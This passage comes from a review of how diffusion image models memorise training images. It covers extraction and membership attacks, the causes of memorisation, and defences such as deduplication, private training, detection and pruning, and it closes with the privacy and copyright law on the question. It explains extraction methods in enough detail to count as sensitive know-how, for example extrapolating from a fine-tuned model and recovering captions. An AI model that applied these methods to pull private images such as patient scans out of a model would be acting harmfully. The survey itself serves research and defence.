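| SIDE | ImageNet | 2,560 | 1 | 0 |
| SIDE | LAION (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 512,000 | about 30 | 0 |
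| MGE | CIFAR-10 | 131,072 | 141 | 55 |
| MGE | CIFAR-100 | 131,072 | 358 | 129 |
| MGE | LAION (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 250,000 | 27 | 7 |

The two attacks count matches differently. Both use the relative distance that Carlini and colleagues introduced. Chen and colleagues count CIFAR-10 matches up to 1.4, which means the nearest training image can be up to 70% as far away as the average of the nearest 50. Mei and colleagues require a value below 0.9, or 45%, and check the matches by eye. They relax the limit to 1.3 for two collections of faces and animals, where close copies are rare. The CIFAR-10 model in the SIDE experiments had also made about 2,048 passes through its training data, far more than a large web-trained model would.

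The Stable Diffusion results warrant even more caution. Chen and colleagues compared their outputs only with images that Hong and colleagues had already found to be memorised, so the test could not reveal new ones. Mei and colleagues used the captions of the 500 most duplicated images as prompts, which gives the attacker much of the information available in the earlier caption-based attack.

When Mei and colleagues reproduced SIDE on CIFAR-10, it recovered 96 images, while MGE recovered 141. But MGE's result depends on one precise combination of settings. Slightly changing the steering strength, the number of altered versions or the number of parallel branches reduced the yield to between 57 and 70, which is below SIDE's 96 and not far above the 55 from ordinary sampling, though MGE found its images much faster. Switching off steering alone reduced the yield to six, so steering does have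 an effect. The CIFAR-100 result is more reliable, since three runs recovered 346, 351 and 358 images.

### Models fine-tuned on a few images

Many people fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a handful of pictures to make it draw a particular person, object or style. DreamBooth, one common method, adjusts most of the model's weights, while LoRA trains a small add-on. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) cites a study of CivitAI, a site for sharing such models, which flagged 33,804 of 221,304 uploads (about 15%) as targeting real people. This shows why extraction from those models matters, though not that they leak their training photographs.

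An attacker can usually download both the fine-tuned model and the original. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, use the difference between the two. They assume that fine-tuning moves the model a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from what it used to generate towards the new images. The attack continues in the same direction. If $\epsilon$ is the original model's noise prediction and $\epsilon'$ is the fine-tuned model's, the attacker uses

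$$\epsilon' + (w-1)(\epsilon'-\epsilon), \qquad w = 1/\lambda .$$

For example, if fine-tuning had moved the model a third of the way, $w$ would be 3. When the attacker knows the caption, they give it to the fine-tuned model and give the original model an empty prompt.

Wu and colleagues generate 50 pictures for each training image and group the similar ones. They tighten the similarity requirement until the number of groups equals the number of training images, then keep the most central picture from each group. The attacker therefore needs to know, or guess, how many training images there were.

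The table shows the proportion of training images recovered when the caption is known, at two SSCD cut-offs. The last row covers ten models that people shared on Hugging Face, each trained on 5 to 138 images.

| Training images | DreamBooth, above 0.7 | DreamBooth, above 0.6 | LoRA, above 0.7 | LoRA, above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 artists, 10 paintings each | 6% | 22% | 1% | 5% |
| 30 objects, 4 to 6 photographs each | 25% | 45% | 4% | 18% |
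| Ten shared models | 13% | 38% | 2% | 11% |

Wu and colleagues put their yield at about 20% in most cases, which fits the looser cut-off better than the strict one. These shares are still far higher than the fraction of a percent that MGE recovered from CIFAR-10. They also tested FLUX.1, a newer model, but its yield is unclear because its results table repeats numbers from their image-quality table.

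The attack depends heavily on the caption. In a test on four artists, it recovered 35% of the paintings with the full caption and none with an empty prompt, using the looser cut-off. But an attacker can work out part of the caption by comparing the layers that process the prompt before and after fine-tuning. This revealed names such as Monet and Matisse when the captions were short, and the attack recovered 15% of the paintings with a guessed three-word caption. Some people also publish the caption alongside the model, because other users need it to generate the intended subject.

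## Which images are memorised, and what reduces it?

Fine-tuned models train many times on a handful of pictures, and attackers can recover a large share of those pictures. Repetition is therefore a likely cause of memorisation, but captions, the size of the training set and the image itself also matter.

### Duplicates and captions

An image with 100 copies in the training set gets 100 times as much training as an image with one. López Amado and colleagues isolated this effect in the experiment described earlier, where the model could recover the same images from far more noise once they had appeared at least eight times. Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion also had many near-duplicates, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this probably exaggerates the role of duplication, because they deliberately searched the most duplicated images.

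Captions seem to matter about as much. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli and colleagues found that models trained with captions commonly copied their training images, while models trained without captions often did not. A specific caption can identify a single training image, and, as explained earlier, the ideal denoiser needs only a unique caption to return the image. A caption shared by thousands of different pictures doesn't single any of them out. They therefore proposed varying the captions during training and adding random words to the prompt during generation.

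### Small training sets and long training

A network starts to memorise only after enough training, and the more images it trains on, the longer this takes. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. Throughout training, they measured the quality of the generated faces and the share that were copies, judged by the one-third rule that Dodson and colleagues used.

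With a network of 4 million parameters, the faces became good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images. Copies appeared later, at a time proportional to the number of images $n$:

$$\tau_{\text{gen}} \approx 100{,}000, \qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,n .$$

With 1,000 training faces, copying would begin after about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 faces, after about 3 million. If training stops after the pictures become good but before copying begins, the network produces good new faces and no copies. With fewer than about 330 faces, the network starts copying before its pictures are good.

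For all but the smallest sets, each step used 512 images, so 300$n$ steps amount to about 150,000 passes through the data regardless of $n$. However, how often the network trains on each image does not fully explain when copying begins. When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, every network had trained on each of its images equally often after a given number of steps, yet copying still began later with more images, in proportion to their number.

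Bonnaire and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn. The ideal denoiser has a smooth part, which would be much the same for any large sample of faces, and sharp jumps between individual training images. Networks learn smooth functions first. As the number of training images $n$ grows, the jumps become more irregular and take longer to learn. In a simplified network that trains only its last layer, the researchers could calculate how long each part takes to learn. The time needed to learn each component is inversely proportional to an eigenvalue of a certain matrix. The eigenvalues fall into two groups, one giving a short time that does not depend on $n$ and the other a long time that grows with it.

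Doubling the network's width halved both the training time it took to produce good faces and the training time before it began to memorise images. If the training set is larger than a certain size, which depends on the network, the network lacks the capacity to memorise it however long it trains.

Other models can memorise images in far fewer than 150,000 passes. These experiments used a simple training algorithm, and Bonnaire and colleagues found on artificial data that Adam, the algorithm most developers use, reaches both stages in far fewer steps. The CIFAR-10 model that Chen and colleagues attacked was copying images after about 2,048 passes. The rule also describes the training set as a whole rather than individual images. A picture with 1,000 duplicates is repeated 1,000 times in a single pass, so a model could memorise it long before any other image.

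### Unusual images or typical ones

Carlini and colleagues found signs that unusual images are especially vulnerable to privacy attacks. They extracted three unusual images from Imagen, and in their membership tests on CIFAR-10, the images that were easiest to identify as members all looked very different from the rest of the collection. A common explanation is that once a model has learned the usual patterns, unusual images cause most of its remaining error, so further training concentrates on them.

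Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, reach the opposite conclusion about which images are memorised first. They used the random hierarchy model, the artificial dataset described earlier, but made some of its rules more common than others, which gave every string of symbols a known probability. They trained on 20,000 distinct strings out of about 6.4 billion possible ones. At each checkpoint they generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings appeared for the first time. On average, strings built from common parts appeared earlier.

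The networks also began copying parts of strings before they copied whole ones. Some overlap with the training set happens by chance, so the researchers corrected for it. If a fraction $f$ of all valid versions of some part occur in the training set, and a fraction $r$ of the generated versions do, the excess is

$$\lambda = \frac{r-f}{1-f} .$$

For example, if the training set contains 40% of the valid versions and 70% of the generated versions appear in it, $\lambda$ is 0.5, as if the model copied half of its outputs and drew the rest evenly from all valid versions. $\lambda$ rose first for the most common parts, before any whole strings were copied, so a check for whole copies would have missed the rise.

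The pattern also held for photographs. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 CelebA faces and used 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, to estimate how typical each face was. The model recovered typical faces earlier in training. Just before copying began, it also overproduced common features, which the researchers call "slop". On the artificial data, more varied training sets took longer to memorise.

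These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. A membership test depends on how much training on an image improves the model's denoising of it, and training can improve this more for an unusual picture than for a typical face. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured when an image first appears among generated samples, which tends to count images that the model produces often as memorised earlier. López Amado and colleagues found that a model can hold unusual images that sampling almost never produces, and this second measure would count them as memorised late or not at all.

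The Imagen result doesn't settle the question either. Those three images were generated from captions, which can produce pictures that free generation rarely would. Carlini and colleagues also did not test ordinary images without duplicates on Imagen, so they could not show that unusual images were more exposed. The evidence is consistent with typical images appearing first in free generation, and with unusual ones being easier to detect and sometimes retrievable with the right caption. A direct test would compare typical and unusual captioned images, all without duplicates, in the same model.

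### Removing one image from the training set

Most generated pictures are not copies, and it is natural to ask how much any one training image contributes to them. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured this by removing one image, or all the images of one person or artist, and generating the picture again from the same noise. For an original output $y$ and the version $y'_i$ generated without item $i$, they define the counterfactual radius as the largest change that any single removal causes:

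$$\mathrm{CR}(y) = \max_i\, d(y, y'_i) .$$

Training a new model for every removal would take too much computation. Dai and Gifford instead trained several smaller models on different overlapping parts of the data and averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they dropped every model that had trained on that artist's work. In principle, 12 models are enough to cover 744 artists if each artist is assigned to a different set of 6 models, because there are 924 such sets.

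Across 24 such ensembles, trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew, which Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. The decay also appeared when they removed a person or an artist, and when they kept the share of data removed constant. Averaging might dilute a single image's influence, since some of the models never trained on it. To test this, they retrained 1,280 ordinary models on handwritten digits, each without one image, and the radius again fell when the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images.

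They also found that the most similar training image is often not responsible for an output. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest match in the training set was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged. With a training set of 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the closest match's painter changed the picture significantly.

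Attribution decay describes typical outputs, so a model can show it and still have memorised a few images. Dai and Gifford measured at most 100 outputs per ensemble in the main experiment, or 2,400 in total. They put the rate of copying by large commercial models at around one output in a million. At that rate, 2,400 outputs would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including a copy. They also note that a model trained on vast amounts of data can still produce an attributable picture.

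A picture can also be a copy without being attributable to any one file. If a photograph has 100 duplicates, removing one leaves 99, and the model may reproduce it just as well. In *The Art Newspaper* article *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked Dai about removing all of David Hockney's work from a training set. Dai replied that the model might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and other traces of it. Low attributability therefore does not show that a picture is original. Dai and Gifford suspect that removing duplicates could make outputs easier to attribute by reducing this redundancy.

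### Deduplication, private training and canaries

Removing duplicates is the simplest remedy. Carlini and colleagues used a similarity tool to remove 5,275 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, retrained, and again generated about a million pictures. The number of extracted images fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. The comparison may not be exact, because the 1,280 came from 16 models, while the paper describes retraining only one.

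A modest reduction makes sense for CIFAR-10, because training repeats every image many times even when the dataset has no duplicates. Carlini and colleagues expected a larger effect on models like Stable Diffusion, and Webster's later counts for versions 1 and 2 are consistent with that expectation. Developers have often removed only images with the same web address and caption, which misses altered copies. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the pictures themselves. Even that would not prevent all copying, since the networks in Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' experiment memorised strings that were all different.

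Differentially private training provides a mathematical guarantee. At each step, the training program limits how much any one image can change the weights, then adds noise to the update. If two training sets $D$ and $D'$ differ by one image, then for any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

Here $M$ is the training procedure, $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure, and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise.

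Carlini and colleagues could not get differentially private training to work on CIFAR-10. Training failed even with a privacy budget $\varepsilon$ of about 50, at which $e^{\varepsilon}$ is roughly 5 × 10²¹ and the guarantee is practically meaningless. It also failed when they only limited each image's influence or only added noise. This was one attempt with one codebase, and they cite other researchers who had trained small diffusion models privately without much loss of quality, so the 2023 failure does not show that private training is impossible for diffusion models.

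A developer can also measure memorisation by planting test images, called canaries. Carlini and colleagues created a pool of images made of random noise and added some of them to the training set. After training, they compared the model's denoising error on the planted canaries with its error on the rest of the pool. The usual measure, exposure, is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{pool size}) - \log_2(\text{rank}),$$

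where the canary with the lowest error has rank 1. The maximum in their experiment was 10, which corresponds to a pool of 1,024. Some canaries reached it after appearing only twice in the training set, although more copies did not always raise the exposure.

This audit needs only one trained model, whereas LiRA needs many. But exposure is based on denoising error, so a high value shows that training on the canary had a detectable effect on the model, not that the model would ever generate it. The canaries are also random noise, which is about as unusual as an image can be, so they are a poor guide to the risk for ordinary photographs.

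### Catching a copy during generation

Developers can try to detect copying while a trained model is generating an image. Wen and colleagues (2024) noticed that a memorised prompt changes the model's prediction unusually strongly. Their widely used signal is the size of the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Hong and colleagues used essentially the same score to search for new memorised prompts.

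Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, explain that the size of the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt works best as a signal at high noise because the probability of an image falls off there at about the same rate in every direction. At low noise, the rate varies by direction, and size alone separates memorised prompts from others poorly. But the direction of the difference becomes useful. Near the end of a memorised run, both predictions lead to the same image, so the difference points in the direction the model would move without the prompt.

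Their score adds the two signals together. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference made by the prompt at timestep $t$, and $s_t$ the promptless prediction, both expressed as directions in which images become more probable. With weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the score is

$$\gamma_1\cos(\Delta_0, s_0)+\gamma_2\lVert\Delta_T\rVert .$$

The score is computed by giving the model the same pure noise twice, labelled once as $t = T$ and once as almost clean, without generating a picture. The second label is false, so the explanation about nearly finished pictures does not strictly apply to this input, although the score works well in practice.

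The table shows the share of memorised prompts detected at a 1% false positive rate, using one noise sample per prompt. Jeon and colleagues' method also measures the curvature of the probability distribution, which takes more computation.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Seconds for ten prompts (version 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 89.6% | 73.9% | 0.4 |
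| Jeon and colleagues | 90.8% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Asthana and Belagiannis | 93.5% | 79.1% | 1.1 |

The memorised prompts in this test came from Webster, and the others came from sources including COCO, GPT-4 and a collection of user prompts. As in Liang and You's membership tests, some of the success may be due to differences between the sources.

Each cross-attention layer in the network has several heads, which separately control how parts of the picture draw on the prompt's words. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* finds that, for memorised prompts, a few heads in the first four of the 16 layers respond far more strongly to the prompt than the others do. Its method picks the three or four most responsive heads in each of those four layers and removes the part of their output that the prompt caused.

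On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the average SSCD score, which measures copying, from 0.51 to 0.16, and on version 2.0 from 0.63 to 0.27. The CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, fell from 0.30 to 0.26 on version 1.4 and from 0.29 to 0.27 on version 2.0. Applying the method to all 16 layers of version 1.4 reduced the SSCD score further, to 0.07, but the CLIP score fell to 0.17. Suppressing the least responsive heads had almost no effect on copying.

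Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Memories*, use a symptom that is sometimes visible in the finished picture. With Stable Diffusion 1's default sampler, copies often have broken details, because strong guidance makes the sampler take steps that are too large. They measure the normal size of each step $\delta_t$ on ordinary prompts and define a stable range,

$$\mu_t-\gamma\sigma_t \;\le\; \lVert\delta_t\rVert \;\le\; \mu_t+\gamma\sigma_t ,$$

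where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ might be 3. When a run leaves the range, the method pulls it back without starting again or changing the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Huang and colleagues report that no copies remained, at a cost of about 0.01 seconds per image.

All these methods control what a model produces without changing its weights. A company that runs its own image service can apply them to every request, but someone who downloads an open model can switch them off.

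### Erasing an image or blocking one route to it

Two other methods permanently remove, or prune, the parts of the network that respond most to a memorised prompt. NeMo removes whole neurons from the cross-attention layers, and Wanda removes individual weights elsewhere in the same blocks. After either one, the original prompt usually stops producing the memorised image.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding DoRI*, tested whether the image was really gone. They bypassed the words and searched directly for a text embedding $y$, the set of vectors into which the text encoder turns a prompt. At each step they added fresh noise to the memorised image $x$, measured the pruned model's denoising error $L$, and adjusted the embedding to reduce it:

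$$y \leftarrow y-\eta\,\nabla_y L(x,\epsilon,y,t) .$$

After 50 adjustments, they generated ten pictures from pure noise with the new embedding. The table gives the average SSCD score and, in brackets, the share of images for which at least one of the ten pictures scored above 0.7.

| Model and images | Original prompt | Embedding found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model, memorised images | 0.90 (98%) | – |
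| After NeMo, memorised images | 0.33 (20%) | 0.91 (99%) |
| After Wanda, memorised images | 0.20 (0%) | 0.76 (72%) |
| Unaltered model, other images | 0.17 (0%) | 0.48 (0%) |

The last row is essential because a long enough search could put the picture into the text embedding itself. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding contains 59,136 numbers, more than the 16,384 in the latent. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that putting an image the model has not memorised into the embedding takes over 500 adjustments. The pruned images needed only 50, so the model must still have supplied much of their content.

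The search shows that the original caption is only one of many inputs that can reproduce the image, though it is not an extraction attack, because it uses the training image. *Finding DoRI* also ran 100 searches for the same image from random embeddings, far from that of its caption, and found embeddings that reproduced it throughout the space. Sharma and Martiniani's cycling runs support this too, since some memorised images persisted after they removed the prompt.

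Suppressing a few attention heads reduces copying, which shows that the prompt acts through them, but the image isn't necessarily stored there. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that different pruning methods identify different weights for the same image, and that different embeddings reproduce it through different patterns of activity.

They instead fine-tune the whole model while repeatedly searching for embeddings that still produce the image, and report that this removes images more reliably than pruning. But when the search finds no such embedding, a different kind of search might still find one. As with the unlearning scores discussed earlier, comparing the model with one retrained without the image would give better evidence that the image is gone.

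## What follows for privacy?

An image that remains in a model after an attempt to erase it is a privacy problem if it shows a person and others can recover it. The severity depends on what an attacker already has and what the model adds.

### One patient's scan

Suppose a hospital trains a diffusion model on chest X-rays from its HIV clinic, with captions giving each patient's age, sex and findings. A chest X-ray doesn't normally show that someone has HIV, but anyone who knows where the collection came from can infer it.

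In an extraction attack, someone who has never seen a patient's X-ray gets the model to produce a near-copy and learns whatever it shows, such as a pacemaker or an old fracture. The copy comes without a name, so the attacker needs something else to connect it to a person, perhaps a caption with an unusual combination of age and findings, or another scan of the same patient. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* that a synthetic copy can be traced back to the original patient.

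In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has part of the X-ray, such as a journal figure cropped to one lung, and tries to recover the rest. The attacker gains only the hidden part, and it may be wrong, because a model that has learned what chests look like will draw a convincing second lung for anyone. An attacker who mistakes an invented shadow for a real one will believe something false about the patient.

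In membership inference, the attacker already has the whole X-ray and learns only whether the hospital trained on it. Carlini and colleagues call this a "mild privacy breach" and rank it as the weakest of the three attacks. But their ranking reflects how much of the image the attacker recovers, not how much harm the attack does. If the hospital trained only on patients with HIV, an insurer with a named X-ray could learn that patient's HIV status from a yes-or-no answer, while an extracted X-ray with no name might harm nobody. If the hospital trained on all its X-ray patients, the same answer would reveal only that the patient had been there. Membership tests on single images are also often wrong, so the insurer might conclude that someone has HIV when they don't.

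### What access each attack needs

The table sets out the three attacks on this patient, with the access that the methods described earlier require.

| Attack | Attacker starts with | Attacker gains | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A guessed caption | The X-ray | Text prompts are enough |
| Extraction by Sharma and Martiniani's cyclic denoising | Nothing about the patient | The X-ray, if a run happens to settle on it | Control of the sampler |
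| Reconstruction | Part of the X-ray | The hidden part | Control of the sampler, plus the model's noise predictions to choose the best completion |
| Membership inference | The whole X-ray | The fact that the hospital used it | Usually the noise predictions; sometimes an image-to-image tool |

The most powerful attack can therefore require the least access. A hospital that lets outsiders enter only text prompts is still vulnerable to this attack if they can guess the captions.

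Publishing the weights gives everyone every kind of access in the table. An attacker can generate millions of pictures without a company noticing or limiting the requests, and can switch off any filter that blocks copies of training images. If the hospital fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can also compare the two versions. The developer can't withdraw models that people have already downloaded, so they remain exposed to attacks invented later. Openness also let outside researchers examine Stable Diffusion far more closely than they could have examined a closed service. For a model trained on patient scans, though, the hospital could give auditors access without publishing the weights.

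### Do synthetic scans protect patients?

Hospitals have a good reason to want synthetic images, because researchers need scans, privacy rules restrict sharing them, and a generated scan seems to belong to no real patient. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues noted that some researchers were proposing diffusion models to protect the people in real images, and that commercial tools already claimed to do this. They warned that the models may be unfit for this purpose.

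Dar and colleagues tested the idea on four medical datasets. They trained latent diffusion models without captions and had each one generate as many scans as it had trained on. Then they used a separate network to look for copies, including any that were mirrored, rotated or slightly different in contrast. For the three-dimensional scans they tried two designs, MedDiff and MONAI, and the table gives both results in that order. For the X-rays they used only a MONAI model.

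| Training set | Training scans | Training scans memorised | Synthetic scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT, regions around plaques | 242 | 43.8%, 40.5% | 91.7%, 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40.2%, 48.2% | 76.1%, 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 24.8%, 30.8% | 37.3%, 51.0% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

If the hospital released 10,000 synthetic X-rays from such a model, about 5,450 would be copies of about 3,260 real ones. A recipient who had a named patient's X-ray could search the release for a match without attacking the model.

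These rates depend on the definition of a copy. Some real patients' scans resemble one another, so Dar and colleagues compared each training scan with its closest match among real scans that the model had not trained on. They set the similarity threshold for a copy so that only 5% of training scans had such a match above it. For the X-rays, the comparison set was as large as the synthetic set, so 5% is a fair baseline for the 32.6%. For the knee and coronary scans, the synthetic set was about four times larger, so chance matches were more likely. If each comparison scan had the same independent chance of matching, the baseline there would be about 19%, still less than half the measured rates.

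The matches are also looser than the near-copies Carlini and colleagues counted. The knee copies kept the overall structure but not the small details. A person labelled 100 pairs for each model checked. Compared with those labels, the detector found 81% to 100% of the copies and correctly classed 86% to 95% of the new scans as new. The true rates of copying could therefore be somewhat different, but copying was clearly common. The small training sets probably explain much of the copying. Dar and colleagues found that more data, smaller networks and altered versions of the training scans reduced it, while overtraining increased it.

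Changing the type of generator doesn't reliably prevent memorisation. A GAN trained on the X-rays produced reasonably good images and essentially no copies, though radiologists preferred the diffusion model's images. On the three-dimensional scans, a transformer-based generator memorised 40% to 58% of its training data, more than the diffusion models did.

Another approach is to generate images and then remove the risky ones. *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis* (Festag, 2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate photographs of eyes and added a filter called the Cone of Privacy. The filter compares features of each generated image with those of the real ones and estimates whether someone could link it to a particular person. In a test with 2,000 photographs of 704 people, it detected more than 97% of the privacy threats.

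The images that passed the filter were less realistic, with an FID of 82.6 compared with 51.3 for the images it rejected. However, near-copies tend to get a low FID anyway. FID also tends to be worse for smaller sets, so the number of images in each group could matter.

A filter that detects 97% of risky images would still let about 30 of every 1,000 through. It also protects only the images that the hospital releases. The model still contains whatever it memorised, so publishing its weights would undo much of the protection. Differentially private training would protect the model as well, provided that the privacy budget is small and the images remain useful.

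### Public photographs can still be private

The images that Carlini and colleagues extracted were already online, but the researchers point out that pictures can end up online unintentionally. LAION, for example, contains medical images of several patients that were released by mistake. In their own illustrations, the researchers used only pictures that public figures had knowingly put online.

If a clinic takes down a leaked photograph, a model that memorised it could still reproduce it. Most leaked photographs probably have few duplicates, which makes memorisation less likely. But an intimate picture that thousands of people repost against someone's will could have as many duplicates as a film poster, and being widely shared does not make its use any more welcome to the person in it.

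### When a model counts as personal data

The GDPR, the European data-protection law, applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If a trained model contains none, its developer can run it without meeting the GDPR's requirements for doing so. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considered this question at the Irish regulator's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and leaves regulators to decide case by case.

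A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of a user obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both assessments must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The developer's evidence can include steps to keep personal data out of the training set and tests of how well the model resists current attacks. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, those attacks include model inversion, which works backwards from a model to typical examples of what it learned.

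Extraction experiments are therefore direct evidence on the legal question, though they don't settle it. A developer could argue that few people would generate 175 million pictures to find 94 copies, so this is not a means anyone is reasonably likely to use. That argument is weaker once researchers have published prompts that work, because anyone can reuse them. If the hospital published the weights, a regulator would also have to consider a wider range of people and methods.

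Membership inference is less clear, because it reveals a fact about a person without recovering any of the image. *AI development meets GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that regulators should also draw on older guidance about whether someone can single out a person, link records or infer information. Learning that a patient attended the HIV clinic looks like such an inference. A hospital that had ruled out extraction might therefore still need to test for membership inference.

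Whether data can identify someone can also depend on who holds the data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-413/23 P, which Festag cites, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. The hospital could match an unnamed X-ray to its own records, while a stranger might be unable to identify the patient.

The anonymity test also matters if the training was unlawful. If the hospital had no legal basis for using the X-rays and the model retains them, the regulator must decide case by case whether the hospital may keep using the model. If a company takes over that model, regulators should ask whether the company checked how the hospital had trained it. But if the hospital first makes the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the model's later operation. Developers therefore have a strong incentive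 to claim that a model no longer retains its training data, and regulators have good reason to ask for more evidence than a low similarity score.

### Does a model contain its training images?

Two courts gave conflicting answers to this question within a week of each other in November 2025. Both cases were about copyright, so neither decided whether a model holds personal data.

In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), the photo agency Getty argued in the High Court that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy that Stability AI had imported into the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, the judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it was or contained a copy. She found that the model did not store Getty's photographs and dismissed this claim.

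The court's finding is weaker evidence about memorisation than it may appear. Both sides agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training images, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, so the court did not have to weigh evidence such as the 94 extracted images. In the same judgment, the court attributed the Getty watermarks that early versions of Stable Diffusion produced to memorisation and overfitting, according to A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. But a watermark repeats across many photographs, so a model that reproduces it can't necessarily reproduce any one of those photographs.

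The Munich case, GEMA v OpenAI, concerned the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce substantial parts of them. Dornis, Ginsburg and Lucchi (2026) report in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich I Regional Court, 2025)* that the court found reproductions of the lyrics inside the model itself, and that the exceptions for text and data mining did not cover these reproductions.

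The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case about six pieces of music and the song generator Suno. Suno argued that its weights held only general statistical patterns. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that the court treated the works as reproducibly contained in the model, because short, open-ended prompts reproduced much of the originals. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in altered and incomplete form.

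German scholars disagree about this reasoning. Förster (2026) cites one who finds the earlier judgment convincing at its core, and also cites Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work and that the output is not fixed until someone generates it. This objection is somewhat persuasive for diffusion models, whose output depends on the prompt and the starting noise, but less so where many different noise samples lead to the same picture.

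A rough calculation suggests that each court's description fits part of a model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 5.6 parameters per training image, or 11 bytes at two bytes per parameter. A small JPEG takes tens of thousands of bytes. The model therefore can't hold separate copies of most of its training images, but it has ample room for a few hundred. Whether it contains a given image may depend on the image.

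None of these rulings is final. The High Court judge let Getty appeal, and the Court of Appeal hearing is due in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026). Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even a win for Getty might affect only the downloadable model, because the weights behind the web version stay on servers abroad. OpenAI's appeal is before a higher court in Munich, and Suno may also appeal.

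The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the matter soon either. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, includes questions about training a language model on news articles. Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges to declare those questions inadmissible, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, press release, 3 November 2026).

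Privacy claims can succeed or fail regardless of what the courts decide about copies. For example, a new picture of a recognisable person may be personal data even though it copies no photograph, and a memorised picture of an empty room may infringe copyright without exposing anyone.

### What a person could prove with the test

Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained an open model on their portrait might download the model, noise the portrait to $t$ = 250 and denoise it. As explained earlier, getting a faithful likeness back shows very little about whether the portrait was in the training data.

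Someone testing whether a model trained on a portrait could learn more by adding heavier noise to it and using suitable controls, such as unpublished shots from the same session. If the model recovers only the published portrait, it has probably trained on that image or a near-duplicate. The result would not show which website the developer took the portrait from, or that a stranger could extract it from a prompt or from pure noise.

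If the model doesn't return the portrait, that proves even less about whether the developer trained on it. Large models memorise few of their training images, so the developer could have used the picture without leaving a detectable trace. The developer's own records, if complete, would show more directly whether it did. With a closed service, the person might also have to upload the portrait to run a rough version of the test, which would give the company another copy.

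Erasure is harder to prove. For the reasons given earlier, the similarity score can fall when a company hasn't removed the portrait from its model, or stay the same when it has. The useful test is to compare the model with one retrained without the portrait. The person can't produce that retrained model, but a regulator could ask the company for it. If the model is open, even complete erasure applies only to the new version, and anyone who downloaded the old weights still has them.
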